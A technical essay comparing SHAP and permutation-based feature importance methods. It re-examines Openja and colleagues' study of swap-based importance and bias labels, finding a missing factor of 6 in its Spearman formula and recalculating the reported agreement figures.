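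Mean absolute SHAP can also be positive for a feature whose shuffle score is zero. Suppose a bank stores home ownership in two columns that always match, and its model returns the applicant's income (0 or 1) if the columns differ and 0 otherwise. Shuffling income doesn't change the output, because the columns still match. But interventional SHAP holds one column fixed while drawing the other, which creates rows where they differ. If income and ownership are independent and each is 0 or 1 equally often, income's mean absolute SHAP is 1/12. The rule that mean absolute SHAP cannot exceed the row-by-row shuffle score can therefore fail when features are correlated.

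Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend shuffling each column separately before computing SHAP values. They prove that a small average SHAP value then justifies discarding the feature. The shuffling adds more implausible rows, which makes sense if the aim is to learn what the function does everywhere. This approach may also be easier to understand. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated a version of SHAP that draws each absent feature separately as the clearest.

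### The case for fidelity to the data

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) consider models that make the same predictions on the data manifold, meaning all realistic rows. If X₁ and X₂ are exact copies, f = X₁ and f = X₂ are two such models. Interventional SHAP gives all the credit to X₁ in the first model and to X₂ in the second, while conditional SHAP explains both models in the same way.

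This matters if someone wants to hide what a model does. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then adjusted it to suppress its dependence on sex. The adjusted network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data. Its overall interventional score for sex fell to zero, while the conditional scores stayed similar.

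A defender of interventional SHAP can reply that zero is correct, because changing the sex column would no longer affect the output. Other columns may still carry the same information, as Datta and colleagues found when they removed gender from a model, but that is a question about the data, which conditional SHAP helps to answer. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict mortality without body mass index, and conditional SHAP still gave body mass index some credit because it was correlated with features in the model. This would be useful to an auditor looking for stand-ins for a protected characteristic, but misleading to someone debugging the model.

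The outlier experiment by Frye and colleagues is harder to answer because the correct explanation comes from how they built the data, which does not favour either formula in advance. They generated rows of 20 features. In normal rows, all the features were near the same value, either 0 or 1. In the 1% of rows that were outliers, the first five features were near the opposite value. A model detected every outlier, and a correct explanation had to give those five features the largest SHAP values. Interventional SHAP failed for a quarter of outliers when there was almost no noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional SHAP failed far less often. Interventional SHAP failed because mixing values from different rows creates new outliers, which distort the predictions used for comparison.

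Hooker and Mentch object to shuffling for a different reason. They argue that a flexible model's predictions on the unrealistic rows it creates are unreliable, so shuffling reveals little about the process that generated the data. When they apply shuffling to the true formula in their simulation, it gives the right ranking whatever the correlation.

Chen and colleagues found some support for using conditional SHAP in scientific discovery. They took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional SHAP did. But interventional SHAP did about as well when they fitted an elastic net instead, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while the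 conditional calculation took six hours.

Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, still calls the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP "not a settled matter", but prefers conditional SHAP for questions about information. The evidence supports the view of Chen and colleagues that the choice depends on the purpose. Interventional SHAP suits questions about how a model responds when its inputs change, provided the analyst accepts that some of the changed inputs are unrealistic, while conditional SHAP suits questions about what information the features carry.

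### Conditional swapping

A swap can also preserve correlation. Conditional swapping draws each replacement from values that are likely given the rest of the row, so a person with 30 years of experience might receive an age of 49 or 57, but not 20.

*Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2026) analyses a common way to do this. The analyst fits a model that predicts the feature from the other features, then shuffles the prediction errors among the rows and adds them to the predictions. Suppose this model predicts an age of 52 for someone who is 55, an error of +3. If the shuffle replaces that error with −1 from another row, the person's new age is 51. The importance score is the resulting rise in the main model's prediction error.

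Given enough data, the method draws from the correct distribution if the errors are independent of the other features. This independence holds for jointly normal features but generally fails for correlated two-valued ones. If a feature is coded 0 or 1, someone with a predicted value of 0.9 could receive an error of 0.4 and end up with an impossible value of 1.3. The results of Reyero Lobo and colleagues also cover other ways of drawing values, so an analyst could draw a 1 with the predicted probability and a 0 otherwise. Borgonovo and colleagues keep numeric replacements within the observed range by converting values to a normal scale before shuffling the errors and converting them back afterwards.

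The main guarantee is that the score of a feature that adds no information once the others are known tends to zero if either the replacement values come from the right distribution or the main model learns to ignore useless features. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove this and call it double robustness. The main alternative is to retrain the model without the feature and compare errors, which requires both models to be accurate. In a linear example with normal features, the bias of the conditional swap shrinks as one over the square of the number of training rows, while the bias of retraining shrinks only as one over that number.

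For a useful feature, the score under squared error approaches twice the total Sobol' index, defined here as the rise in error when the best possible predictor loses that feature. Averaging the predictions over k replacement values before computing the error changes the factor from 2 to 1 + 1/k, and either factor is easy to correct for. Reyero Lobo and colleagues also provide a significance test whose false-positive rate exceeds its nominal level by at most the total variation distance between the estimated and true conditional distributions.

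On simulated data with 50 correlated features and interactions, the conditional scores approached the true index, and scores for useless features varied less than they did with retraining. Ordinary permutation importance also gave the useless features no importance there, so correlation does not always mislead it. Another experiment added an artificial feature with no extra information to breast cancer data and varied its correlation with the real features. Conditional swapping gave the artificial feature no importance, and the significance test found real features significant while controlling false positives.

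Output-distribution scores do not work with conditional swapping. If the replacement values come from the correct conditional distribution, the altered rows have the same joint distribution as the original ones. The model's outputs then have the same distribution too, so the score is zero for every feature of every model. Conditional swapping works only with scores that compare outputs row by row or against the true outcomes.

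### Matching the two methods

An ordinary shuffle should be compared with interventional SHAP, because both ignore correlation when they replace values, and a conditional swap with conditional SHAP. Mixing these pairings can reverse a ranking even without any interaction or estimation error. Let f = X₁ + c × X₃, where X₂ is again a copy of X₁ and X₃ is balanced and independent of both.

| Method | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ if c = 0.8 | X₃ if c = 0.4 |
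|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP, interventional | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Shuffle, row by row | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Conditional swap, row by row | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

When c is 0.8, both unconditional methods rank X₁ first and both conditional methods rank X₃ first. An analyst who compared interventional SHAP with a conditional swap would get different rankings only because the two methods fill in values differently. It is easy to make this comparison by accident because, as Gnasso notes, recent releases of the SHAP software for tree models use the interventional form by default.

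The two rankings can disagree even when the versions match. When c is 0.4, conditional SHAP ranks the two copies above X₃, while the conditional swap gives the copies zero importance. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that conditional importance counts only what a feature adds after all the others, whereas Shapley importance averages a feature's contribution over every order in which features can be added, and so divides shared information among the features that carry it. Here, each copy adds nothing once the other is known, but the two together contribute more than X₃.

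Correlation can reverse the usual order of the variance measures, in which the total index is the largest. If f = X₁ and X₂ is a copy of X₁, each feature has a first-order index of 1, a Shapley effect of 0.5 and a total index of 0.

A conditional swap can also give a low rank to a feature that the model relies on heavily. In the ten-feature simulation, Borgonovo and colleagues calculated that raising the correlation between the first two features from 0 to 0.9 cuts their true conditional scores from 0.167 to 0.033. Both features then rank below an independent feature with half their coefficient.

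Treating the copies as one feature removes the conflict. In the table's model, shuffling both columns together gives the pair a score of 0.50, as do both forms of SHAP. For f = X₁ − X₂, all three methods give the pair a score of zero. The analyst can no longer rank the two copies against each other, but the data contain no information about which one matters.

### Accuracy outside the data

Permutation importance needs a further assumption if the aim is to learn about the world. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* analyses how well a trained model's importance scores estimate those of the best possible predictor. For permutation importance, the proof requires "support positivity", which means that after the features are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, every combination of values occurs with at least some minimum density. Without this assumption, a model can be accurate on all the real data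 but badly wrong on the shuffled rows.

The paper calls this a strong assumption because it limits how closely features can depend on each other. Age and experience violate it. SAGE, a Shapley method that divides a model's predictive performance among its features, has the same requirement when it fills in absent features without regard to the others. The conditional versions of both methods do not need this assumption, but they need a good estimate of the conditional distribution.

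An analyst who only wants to describe one fitted model doesn't need the assumption, since the model's output on an impossible row is still a fact about that model. But another model with the same accuracy may give a different output on that row, which is one reason rankings can change after retraining.

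## How closely did the rankings agree in the direct comparison?

Openja and colleagues ranked the features of four datasets by mean absolute SHAP and by their own swap scores, and concluded that the two rankings are very similar. For swaps of a single feature, their agreement figures run from 0.85 to 0.99, where 1 means identical rankings. But the Spearman formula they used leaves out a factor of 6. With the factor restored, the correlations run from 0.10 to 0.94, and agreement is strong on only one of the four datasets.

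### Datasets and procedure

Each dataset is a table of people, and the model is a logistic regression in every case.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Features | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | The final grade of pupils at two Portuguese schools | 23 | 68% |
| Cleveland Heart | Whether a patient has heart disease | 12 | 84% |
| COMPAS | Whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will reoffend | 5 | 60% |
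| Bank | Whether a client will subscribe to a term deposit | 9 | 69% |

Removing highly correlated features before training took out some strong predictors. The 23 Student features do not include the pupils' earlier grades, which correlate strongly with the final grade, and the five COMPAS features do not include the COMPAS risk score. This may be one reason three of the four models are not very accurate.

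In each of the ten test sets, Openja and colleagues swapped 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the rows and computed mean absolute SHAP on the same share of rows. On the Student data, the SHAP ranking was generally the same at 30%, 50% and 70%, and similar at 10%.

The features at the top of the two rankings overlap a good deal:

| Dataset | Highest swap scores | Highest mean absolute SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Plans for higher education, mother's education, absences | Mother's education, absences, health |
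| Cleveland Heart | Chest pain type, number of major vessels, thal (a heart scan result) | Thal, number of major vessels, chest pain type |
| COMPAS | Age, sex, degree of charge | Age, number of prior offences, degree of charge |
| Bank | Call duration, personal loan, housing loan | Call duration, housing loan, account balance |

The lowest-ranked features overlap too. Both measures rank race last for COMPAS and place a pupil's sex and nursery attendance near the bottom for Student. From these lists and the agreement figures, Openja and colleagues concluded that the single-feature swap "can also be used to explain the important features of the model".

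### The missing factor of 6

They call their agreement figure "stability" and credit the idea to Kalousis, Prados and Hilario (2007), in *Stability of feature selection algorithms*. For m features, their formula is

s = 1 − (sum of squared rank differences) / (m(m² − 1))

The Spearman correlation multiplies the fraction by 6. Without the 6, two exactly reversed rankings score 0.667 instead of −1, because their squared differences sum to m(m² − 1)/3. Unrelated rankings average half that sum, so they score 0.833 on average instead of 0. A reader who treats 0.85 as an ordinary correlation will therefore see strong agreement, although the score is only slightly above the average for unrelated rankings.

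The 6 might have gone missing only from the printed equation, with the calculation itself done correctly. The published ranks rule this out. Openja and colleagues print them for their other procedure, the two-feature swap, and the agreement figures for that swap come from the same formula:

- **COMPAS, Hellinger distance:** race and sex each differ by one place and the other three features match, so the squares sum to 2. Without the 6, the result is 1 − 2/120 = 0.983, which is the printed figure. The true correlation is 0.90.
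- **Bank, Hellinger distance:** the squares sum to 118, and 1 − 118/720 = 0.836, again the printed figure. The true correlation is 0.02.
- **Student, Hellinger distance:** the table lists only 17 of the 23 features, but their squares already sum to 1,486. Even if the other six matched perfectly, the true correlation could not exceed 0.27. The printed figure is 0.862.

The Cleveland table is the exception. Its squared rank differences for the Hellinger distance sum to 134, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.922 without the formula's factor of 6 and 0.53 with it, but the printed figure is 0.879. The table also ranks two features second and none eighth, so it probably contains a mistake.

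For the single-feature swap, the paper prints agreement figures but no ranks. The COMPAS figures still show that the factor of 6 was left out of Spearman's formula. When five features are ranked without ties, the squared rank differences add up to an even number. The formula multiplies that sum by 6, divides it by 120 and subtracts the result from 1, so a true Spearman correlation for COMPAS must be a multiple of 0.1. None of the four printed figures (0.933, 0.95, 0.883 and 0.85) is a multiple of 0.1. They equal 1 − 8/120, 1 − 6/120, 1 − 14/120 and 1 − 18/120, which is what the formula gives without the 6.

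These equations and figures come from the study's manuscript, accepted in October 2023. Openja and colleagues published the study in *Empirical Software Engineering* in 2024. Anyone quoting agreement figures from the journal article can apply the same test to its COMPAS results before treating them as correlations.

### The corrected correlations

No ranks are necessary to correct the figures. Since 1 − s is the fraction without the 6, the Spearman correlation is

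ρ = 1 − 6 × (1 − s)

For the Student data and the Hellinger distance, s is 0.897, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 0.103 = 0.38. The published figures have at most three decimals, so rounding shifts the result by no more than about 0.003. Each cell below gives the published figure followed by the recalculated correlation.

| Dataset | Hellinger | Jensen-Shannon | Total variation | Wasserstein | Chance of scoring as high at random |
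|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.897 → 0.38 | 0.899 → 0.39 | 0.903 → 0.42 | 0.902 → 0.41 | 2–4% |
| Cleveland Heart | 0.985 → 0.91 | 0.988 → 0.93 | 0.99 → 0.94 | 0.986 → 0.92 | Below 0.1% |
| COMPAS | 0.933 → 0.60 | 0.95 → 0.70 | 0.883 → 0.30 | 0.85 → 0.10 | 12–48% |
| Bank | 0.917 → 0.50 | 0.925 → 0.55 | 0.892 → 0.35 | 0.853 → 0.12 | 7–39% |

The last column gives the probability that a random ordering of the same number of features would correlate at least as well with the SHAP ranking, for the best distance through the worst. The COMPAS probabilities are exact, because they come from counting all 120 possible orderings, of which 14 have a correlation of 0.70 or higher and 57 have a correlation of 0.10 or higher. The other rows use a standard approximation.

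Only the Cleveland result supports the claim that the rankings are closely similar. For Cleveland, the typical (root mean square) gap between a feature's two ranks is 1.2 to 1.5 places out of 12, compared with 4.9 for unrelated rankings. For Student, it is more than 7 places out of 23, compared with 9.4 for unrelated rankings.

A correlation of 0.4 across 23 features is less likely to be due to chance than one of 0.7 across five, so the evidence for some agreement is stronger for Student than for COMPAS, although the agreement itself is weaker. On COMPAS and Bank, no distance gives a correlation that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

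Better-than-random agreement is also weak evidence that one method could replace the other. Both are applied to the same fitted model, and a feature with a coefficient near zero will score low on both, so we should expect some positive correlation even if the methods are not interchangeable.

The choice of distance makes a large difference on two datasets. On COMPAS, the correlation falls from 0.70 with the Jensen-Shannon divergence to 0.10 with the Wasserstein distance, though the model and the SHAP ranking are the same. On Bank, it falls from 0.55 to 0.12. The missing factor made this variation look much smaller, because it shrank every difference to a sixth. It did not change the order of the figures, so comparisons such as "Cleveland agrees better than Bank" remain valid.

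### Which features change places

Openja and colleagues published enough to work out the swap rankings for COMPAS. They report that age, sex and degree of charge have the highest swap scores and that race has the lowest, which leaves prior offences in fourth place. The top three can come in six orders. When compared with the SHAP ranks in their table, each order gives a different sum of squared rank differences: 6, 8, 10, 14, 16 or 18. The published figures correspond to sums of 8, 6, 14 and 18, so each figure matches only one order.

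| Ranking | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | Age | Prior offences | Charge | Sex | Race |
| Swap, Hellinger | Age | Sex | Charge | Prior offences | Race |
| Swap, Jensen-Shannon | Age | Charge | Sex | Prior offences | Race |
| Swap, total variation | Sex | Age | Charge | Prior offences | Race |
| Swap, Wasserstein | Sex | Charge | Age | Prior offences | Race |

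Prior offences drop from second place under SHAP to fourth under every distance. Sex is fourth under SHAP but first under two of the distances. An auditor checking this model for sex bias would therefore reach quite different conclusions depending on the method and even the distance used.

Among the features in the Bank data whose positions are known, personal loan differs most between the two rankings. It is eighth of nine under SHAP but in the top three in the swap ranking, a difference of at least five places. That difference squared is at least 25, nearly half of the total of 54 used to calculate the best Bank correlation. Age falls from fourth under SHAP to the bottom three in the swap ranking.

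The Student correlations are low even though the two methods broadly agree on the most and least important features. The three features that Openja and colleagues name as having the highest swap scores rank first, second and fourth under SHAP. The four they name as having the lowest (nursery attendance, parents' cohabitation, father's job and sex) rank between 16th and 21st. If these seven features are at the ends of the swap ranking under every distance, they contribute at most 80 to the sum of squared rank differences, which the published figures imply is roughly 1,180 to 1,250. Nearly all of the disagreement must therefore be among the other 16 features, where a random ordering would contribute about 880 on average.

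The two methods show no positive agreement on the 16 features in the middle. Their ranks correlate at around −0.3, which is within the range expected by chance for two unrelated rankings of 16 features. On this dataset, the methods may be good enough for finding the few most and least important features, but there is no good reason to rely on the order in between.

Openja and colleagues give two different SHAP orders for the Cleveland data. Their text puts chest pain type third and resting blood pressure fifth, while their table puts them sixth and eleventh. With the table's order, the features they name as highest and lowest in the swap ranking would make the sum of squared rank differences at least 34. The correlation could then be no higher than 0.88, which is below all four corrected figures. The strong Cleveland result must therefore rest on another SHAP order, presumably the one in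 the text. For COMPAS, the text puts degree of charge second under SHAP, but only the table's order, with prior offences second, can produce all four published figures.

### Possible explanations

The earlier derivations suggest several reasons for these differences. Openja and colleagues do not report the features' base rates, so the explanations below are hypotheses. The datasets are public, so counting the values in a few columns would test most of these hypotheses.

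An opposite-value swap gives an advantage to two-valued features with one rare category, and mean absolute SHAP does not. The personal loan would therefore move up the swap ranking if few of the bank's clients had one. So would credit default if few had defaulted; it is last under SHAP but somewhere between fourth and sixth in the swap ranking. The same could be true of sex in COMPAS if most defendants are men.

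The housing loan feature would be particularly useful for testing whether the code compares output distributions or compares predictions row by row. It ranks second under SHAP and has one of the highest swap scores under three of the distances. If close to half of the clients have a housing loan, comparing output distributions should give it a score near zero, so its high scores would suggest a row-by-row comparison. The impossible Hellinger values for the two-feature swap also suggest this. If the share of clients with a housing loan is far from half, the high scores would fit either reading.

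The limit on how far a value may move would push numeric features down the swap ranking, but not two-valued ones. This fits the results for prior offences in COMPAS and for age and account balance in the Bank data, but not for call duration or school absences, which are numeric yet have high swap scores.

Openja and colleagues say they converted the continuous features in the Cleveland data to categories before training, but in their general description of the method, the split leaves the actual values in place. If most Cleveland features were two-valued, the limit would not have affected them, and differences in the shapes of their distributions could not have changed the order.

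Strong agreement would then be easy to explain if the code compares rows. For base rates from 0.3 to 0.7, the factor 2p(1 − p) in mean absolute SHAP varies only between 0.42 and 0.50, so the SHAP ranking would stay close to a row-by-row ranking, which depends only on the coefficients. The factor |1 − 2p| in a true distribution score ranges from 0 to 0.4 for the same base rates and would change the order much more. SHAP could also agree with a distribution score if the base rates are all far from one half and close to each other, so the explanation also depends on the counts.

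The Cleveland model is the most accurate of the four, at 84% compared with 60–69% for the others. When a model has learned only weak patterns, many of its features have small, similar effects, and minor differences between methods can reorder them. This seems to be the case in the middle of the Student ranking. With only four datasets, though, the link between accuracy and agreement could easily be a coincidence.

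Openja and colleagues do not say whether their SHAP values explain log odds or probabilities. If they used log odds for SHAP and probabilities for the swap, that difference alone could have changed some features' ranks, as it did for the guarantor in the bank's model. Rerunning SHAP on probabilities would show how much the choice affects the ranking.

### Problems with the measurements

Openja and colleagues report that each feature's SHAP score on the Student data increases with the share of rows used, as the swap distances do. This is odd because mean absolute SHAP is an average over rows, so using 70% of the rows should give about the same value as using 10%.

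They may have divided the total by the number of rows in the whole test set instead of the number selected. That would make every score about seven times as large at 70% as at 10%, without changing the ranking.

Another possibility is that they used the selected rows as the background data for SHAP. A small set of rows lies closer to its own average than to the population average, which shrinks the SHAP values by a factor of about √(1 − 1/n) for n rows. The scores would be 13% too low with four rows and 2% too low with 28. This shrinkage doesn't harm the ranking because it affects all features about equally, but a ranking based on four rows would be very noisy. The scores would increase sevenfold under the first explanation but only slightly under the second, so the raw scores in the public repository should show which is right, if either is.

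Openja and colleagues also give no intervals for the agreement figures. The ten test sets could have supplied ten correlations for each distance, and their spread would have shown how stable the agreement is, but each published figure appears to come from a single pair of rankings. The COMPAS figures all correspond to whole-number sums of squared rank differences, which an average of ten different correlations would be unlikely to produce. They also do not say which swap ratio the figures refer to.

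This matters most when comparing the distances. On COMPAS, exchanging two neighbouring features can change the correlation by 0.1, and moving sex from second place to first changes it by more because it also displaces age. If age, sex and degree of charge have nearly equal swap scores, the drop from 0.70 to 0.10 could come from very small differences in those scores. If the scores are far apart in every test set, the drop reflects a real difference between the distances.

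## What does disagreement with the two-feature swap reveal?

Openja and colleagues also tested a procedure that swaps a feature together with an assumed mediator. On three of the four datasets, its rankings agree with SHAP much less than the single-feature rankings do. The researchers concluded that some features can bias a model without being important to it, but the published numbers fit a simpler explanation. A feature's score is a sum with one term for each of its mediators, so features early in the assumed order score highly mostly because they have more terms.

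### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose that a higher income helps the bank's applicants keep up with their payments. Half of the applicants have high incomes, and 80% of these have a clean record, compared with 40% of low earners. Income then affects the score by two routes:

- **Direct:** income → score
- **Indirect:** income → record → score

The record is the mediator. The bank's formula gives income a weight of 2 and the record a weight of 1. Raising someone's income while holding the record fixed adds 2 to the score, which is the direct effect. The higher income also raises the chance of a clean record by 0.4, which adds 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 to the score on average. This is the natural indirect effect, the change from moving the mediator to the value it would have taken at the new income. The total effect is therefore 2 + 0.4 = 2.4.

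The single-feature swap measures only the direct effect, and Openja and colleagues argue that this can mislead. They cite a lawsuit over admissions at Harvard, in which the plaintiff's expert modelled past decisions with a logistic regression. In one example, an Asian-American man had a 25% chance of admission. Changing only his race raised it to 36% if he was white, 77% if he was Hispanic and 95% if he was African-American. This calculation leaves out any influence that race had on the other features.

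### How the two-feature swap works

The procedure needs features ordered from causes to effects. Users can specify part of the order, and a rule based on frequency supplies the rest. If two values tend to occur together, the more common one counts as the earlier cause. Openja and colleagues took this rule from research on cancer progression, where it makes sense because mutations accumulate and the early ones turn up in more patients.

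The ordering rule makes less sense for the Student data, where the only order specified was that sex comes before age. The rule then placed a pupil's extracurricular activities before the mother's education, and weekend drinking before nursery school. The order can also depend on how the data are coded. If 80% of pupils attended nursery school, "attended" is a common value and "did not attend" is rare, so reversing the coding could change the feature's place in the order.

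For each feature and each of its mediators, the procedure then makes two comparisons:

1. Swap the mediator in the selected rows, then swap the feature too, and measure the distance between the outputs before and after the second swap. This is meant to estimate the natural direct effect.
2. Swap the feature, then swap the mediator too, and again measure the distance produced by the second swap. This is meant to estimate the natural indirect effect.

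The two distances add up to a score for the pair, and a feature's score is the sum over all its mediators.

The second comparison does not estimate the natural indirect effect, because the procedure gives the mediator a random value from its opposite category instead of the value it would have taken if the other feature had changed. For example, Ben has a high income and has missed payments. The procedure gives him a low income and no missed payments, although losing income should make missed payments more likely.

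In the bank's model, if we swap every row and compare the scores row by row, the first comparison gives 2 and the second gives 1, for a total of 3. The total would still be 3 if income had no effect on the record and the natural indirect effect were zero. The calculation doesn't use the strength of the causal link, although the procedure checks for statistical dependence before it accepts a pair.

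The general formula follows from the definitions. Let Dᵢ be the row-by-row score of feature i in a single-feature swap. In an additive model, swapping the mediator first does not change the feature's effect, or the reverse, so each pair scores Dᵢ plus the mediator's own D. If feature i has k mediators,

two-feature score = k × Dᵢ + the sum of the mediators' own scores

The two-feature score therefore counts a feature's direct effect k times, once for each mediator. A feature the model ignores still receives the scores of all its mediators. If every feature had the same single-feature score D, the two-feature score would be 2kD, which varies only with the number of mediators. The last feature in the order has no mediators, so it gets no score.

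The COMPAS results show signs that most of a feature's score could come from the mediator. With degree of charge as the mediator, race, sex and prior offences all have a Hellinger score of 0.87, and they also tie under the Jensen-Shannon divergence and total variation. However, age scores much higher with the same mediator, at 2.27.

### Rankings and labels

With the missing factor of 6 restored, the correlations between mean absolute SHAP and the two-feature swap are:

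| Dataset | Hellinger | Jensen-Shannon | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Cleveland Heart | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| COMPAS | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Bank | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 | −0.07 |

Openja and colleagues use the differences between the two rankings to label features. In the Student data, sex ranks 2nd by the two-feature swap with the Hellinger distance but 21st by SHAP, so they call it bias-inducing but less important. They give the same label to extracurricular activities (7th and 22nd) in the Student data, and to personal loan (1st and 8th) and credit default (3rd and 9th) in the Bank data. These four features are their candidates for removal.

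Other features rank high on both measures, and the mother's education ranks first on each. For these features, the paper recommends techniques for reducing bias instead of removal. School absences rank 2nd by SHAP but 22nd by the swap, so they are important but induce less bias.

The labels have no stated cut-off. In the Cleveland data, the resting electrocardiogram, which ranks 5th and 8th, is labelled bias-inducing but less important. Exercise-induced angina has no label, although its ranks of 4th and 7th are also three places apart.

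### The effect of the assumed order

If the number of mediators drives the scores, a feature's position in the assumed order should predict its rank. The study prints Hellinger ranks for 17 of the 23 Student features:

| Feature | Position in order | Two-feature rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Age | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Activities | 3 | 7 | 16 |
| Mother's education | 4 | 1 | 9 |
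| Health | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Family support | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Free time | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| Father's job | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Paid classes | 14 | 12 | 4 |
| Weekend drinking | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Nursery school | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| Parents' cohabitation | 18 | 19 | 1 |
| School support | 19 | 18 | 1 |
| Travel time | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Plans for higher education | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| Guardian | 22 | 23 | 1 |
| Absences | 23 | 22 | 1 |

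The squared differences sum to 72. The other six features hold positions 8, 9, 11, 12, 13 and 15, and the unused ranks are 6, 8, 10, 11, 13 and 14. These features add at least 8 to the sum, if the ranks are matched in the same order, and at most 162, if they are matched in reverse. The full sum is therefore between 80 and 234. With m = 23 features, m(m² − 1) is 12,144, so the Spearman correlation is between 1 − 6 × 234/12,144 = 0.88 and 1 − 6 × 80/12,144 = 0.96.

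The two-feature swap's ranking had a correlation of 0.17 with SHAP's. Sex had one of the lowest scores in the single-feature swap, but it comes first in the feature order and rises to 2nd in the two-feature swap. Absences and plans for higher education had two of the three highest single-feature scores, but they come near the end of the order and fall to 22nd and 21st. Much of sex's high rank is therefore due to its being placed first.

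A real root cause acts through more routes than a late cause, so some link between position and total effect would be reasonable, but only if the causal order is plausible. The frequency rule determined nearly all of this order.

The printed rankings for COMPAS and Bank do not follow the assumed order or match the study's own pair scores. For COMPAS, adding the Hellinger scores over mediators gives 4.85 for age, 4.19 for race, 4.00 for sex, 0.87 for prior offences and nothing for degree of charge. The ranking table instead puts prior offences 2nd, degree of charge 3rd, race 4th and sex 5th.

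Like the sums, the study's text puts age highest, followed by sex and race. Ranking the features by the sums lowers the correlation with SHAP from 0.90 to 0.10. The strong COMPAS agreement may therefore come from a mistake in the ranking table.

Personal loan ranks 7th and credit default 6th out of nine by the Bank sums, but 1st and 3rd in the ranking table. By the sums, neither would be a candidate for the label "bias-inducing but less important".

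The next table compares each feature's position in the order with its printed Hellinger rank and its rank by total pair score. Features without mediators tie for last place.

| Dataset | Position and printed rank | Position and rank from pair scores |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.88 to 0.96 | Some pair scores not printed |
| Cleveland Heart | About 0.6 | 0.95 |
| COMPAS | −0.50 | 0.70 |
| Bank | −0.78 | 0.80 |

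The study gives two different feature orders for the Bank data. The table uses the order listed with the pair scores, while the other order gives −0.30 with the printed ranks. With only five features, the COMPAS figure of 0.70 could easily be due to chance. But the pattern is the same in every dataset when the scores are summed according to the method.

Openja and colleagues acknowledge that the order strongly affects their findings and that a different order would probably change the rankings. They recommend setting it by hand, with help from domain experts and other people affected. Rerunning the Student analysis with sex in several positions would show how much its high rank depends on the order.

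### Removing the labelled features

To test the labels, Openja and colleagues removed one feature at a time, retrained the model and compared the new model with the original. They measured performance with accuracy, precision, recall and F1 (a combination of precision and recall). The fairness measures included gaps between groups in error rates and positive prediction rates. They counted a change as a win or a loss if it was statistically significant and more than negligible in size, and as a tie otherwise.

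| Dataset | Feature removed | Label | Fairness wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Activities | More biased, less important | 0 | 21 | 1 |
| Student | Sex | More biased, less important | 0 | 14 | 8 |
| Student | Absences | Less biased, more important | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| Student | Mother's education | More biased, more important | 0 | 12 | 10 |
| Student | Health | More biased, more important | 0 | 11 | 11 |
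| Cleveland Heart | Age | More biased, less important | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Cleveland Heart | Resting electrocardiogram | More biased, less important | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Cleveland Heart | Oldpeak (an exercise test reading) | Less biased, more important | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Cleveland Heart | Number of major vessels | More biased, more important | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Bank | Personal loan | More biased, less important | 0 | 8 | 0 |
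| Bank | Credit default | More biased, less important | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Bank | Housing loan | Less biased, more important | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Bank | Call duration | More biased, more important | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Removing a feature never significantly improved fairness, including for thal in the Cleveland data and the five COMPAS features, which the table omits. Every performance comparison was a tie. With only ten test sets, the tests may have missed small improvements, but the significant losses in fairness count against the labels. Removing sex, which the method identified as a source of bias, made fairness significantly worse in 8 of 22 comparisons. Removing absences, which the method rated less biased and more important, did so in only 6. In the Bank data, housing loan has a different label from personal loan and credit default but the same results.

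Openja and colleagues say the Student improvements are not statistically significant, but still consider removing bias-inducing, unimportant features the best option. They base this partly on a "T-score", the sum of four performance measures minus the sum of five fairness measures. The performance measures are percentages and the fairness measures are mostly fractions, so performance largely determines the score. For fairness between age groups in the Student data, the original model had a performance total of 233.12 and a fairness total of 1.70, for a T-score of 231.42. Removing the activities feature raised the T-score to 235.87, entirely because performance improved. The fairness total worsened slightly, to 1.71.

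A model can get the highest T-score even when removing a feature has made it less fair on every measure. When fairness was assessed between groups defined by prior offences, removing age from the COMPAS model increased the gap in positive predictions from 0.19 to 0.27 and the gap in false positive rates from 0.17 to 0.34. The other three fairness measures also worsened, but recall rose from 69.6% to 77.1%, and the model without age got the highest T-score of the four compared.

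One of the fairness measures, the disparate impact ratio, also seems to improve the scores of some unfair models. It divides one group's rate of positive predictions by the other's, so 1 means equal treatment. The published values range from 0 to about 7, which suggests that the T-score subtracts the ratio itself. If so, a model that never gives one group a positive prediction can get a better score than one that treats both groups equally.

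The study reports many significant wins after applying three bias-reduction techniques, but these wins come from comparing models with and without the techniques, so they do not show that removing a feature helped. On the Student data, one technique, FairSMOTE, won 58 of 207 comparisons with every feature kept, 60 of 198 with activities removed and 55 of 198 with sex removed, which is between 28% and 30% in each case.

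### Shapley values that use causal structure

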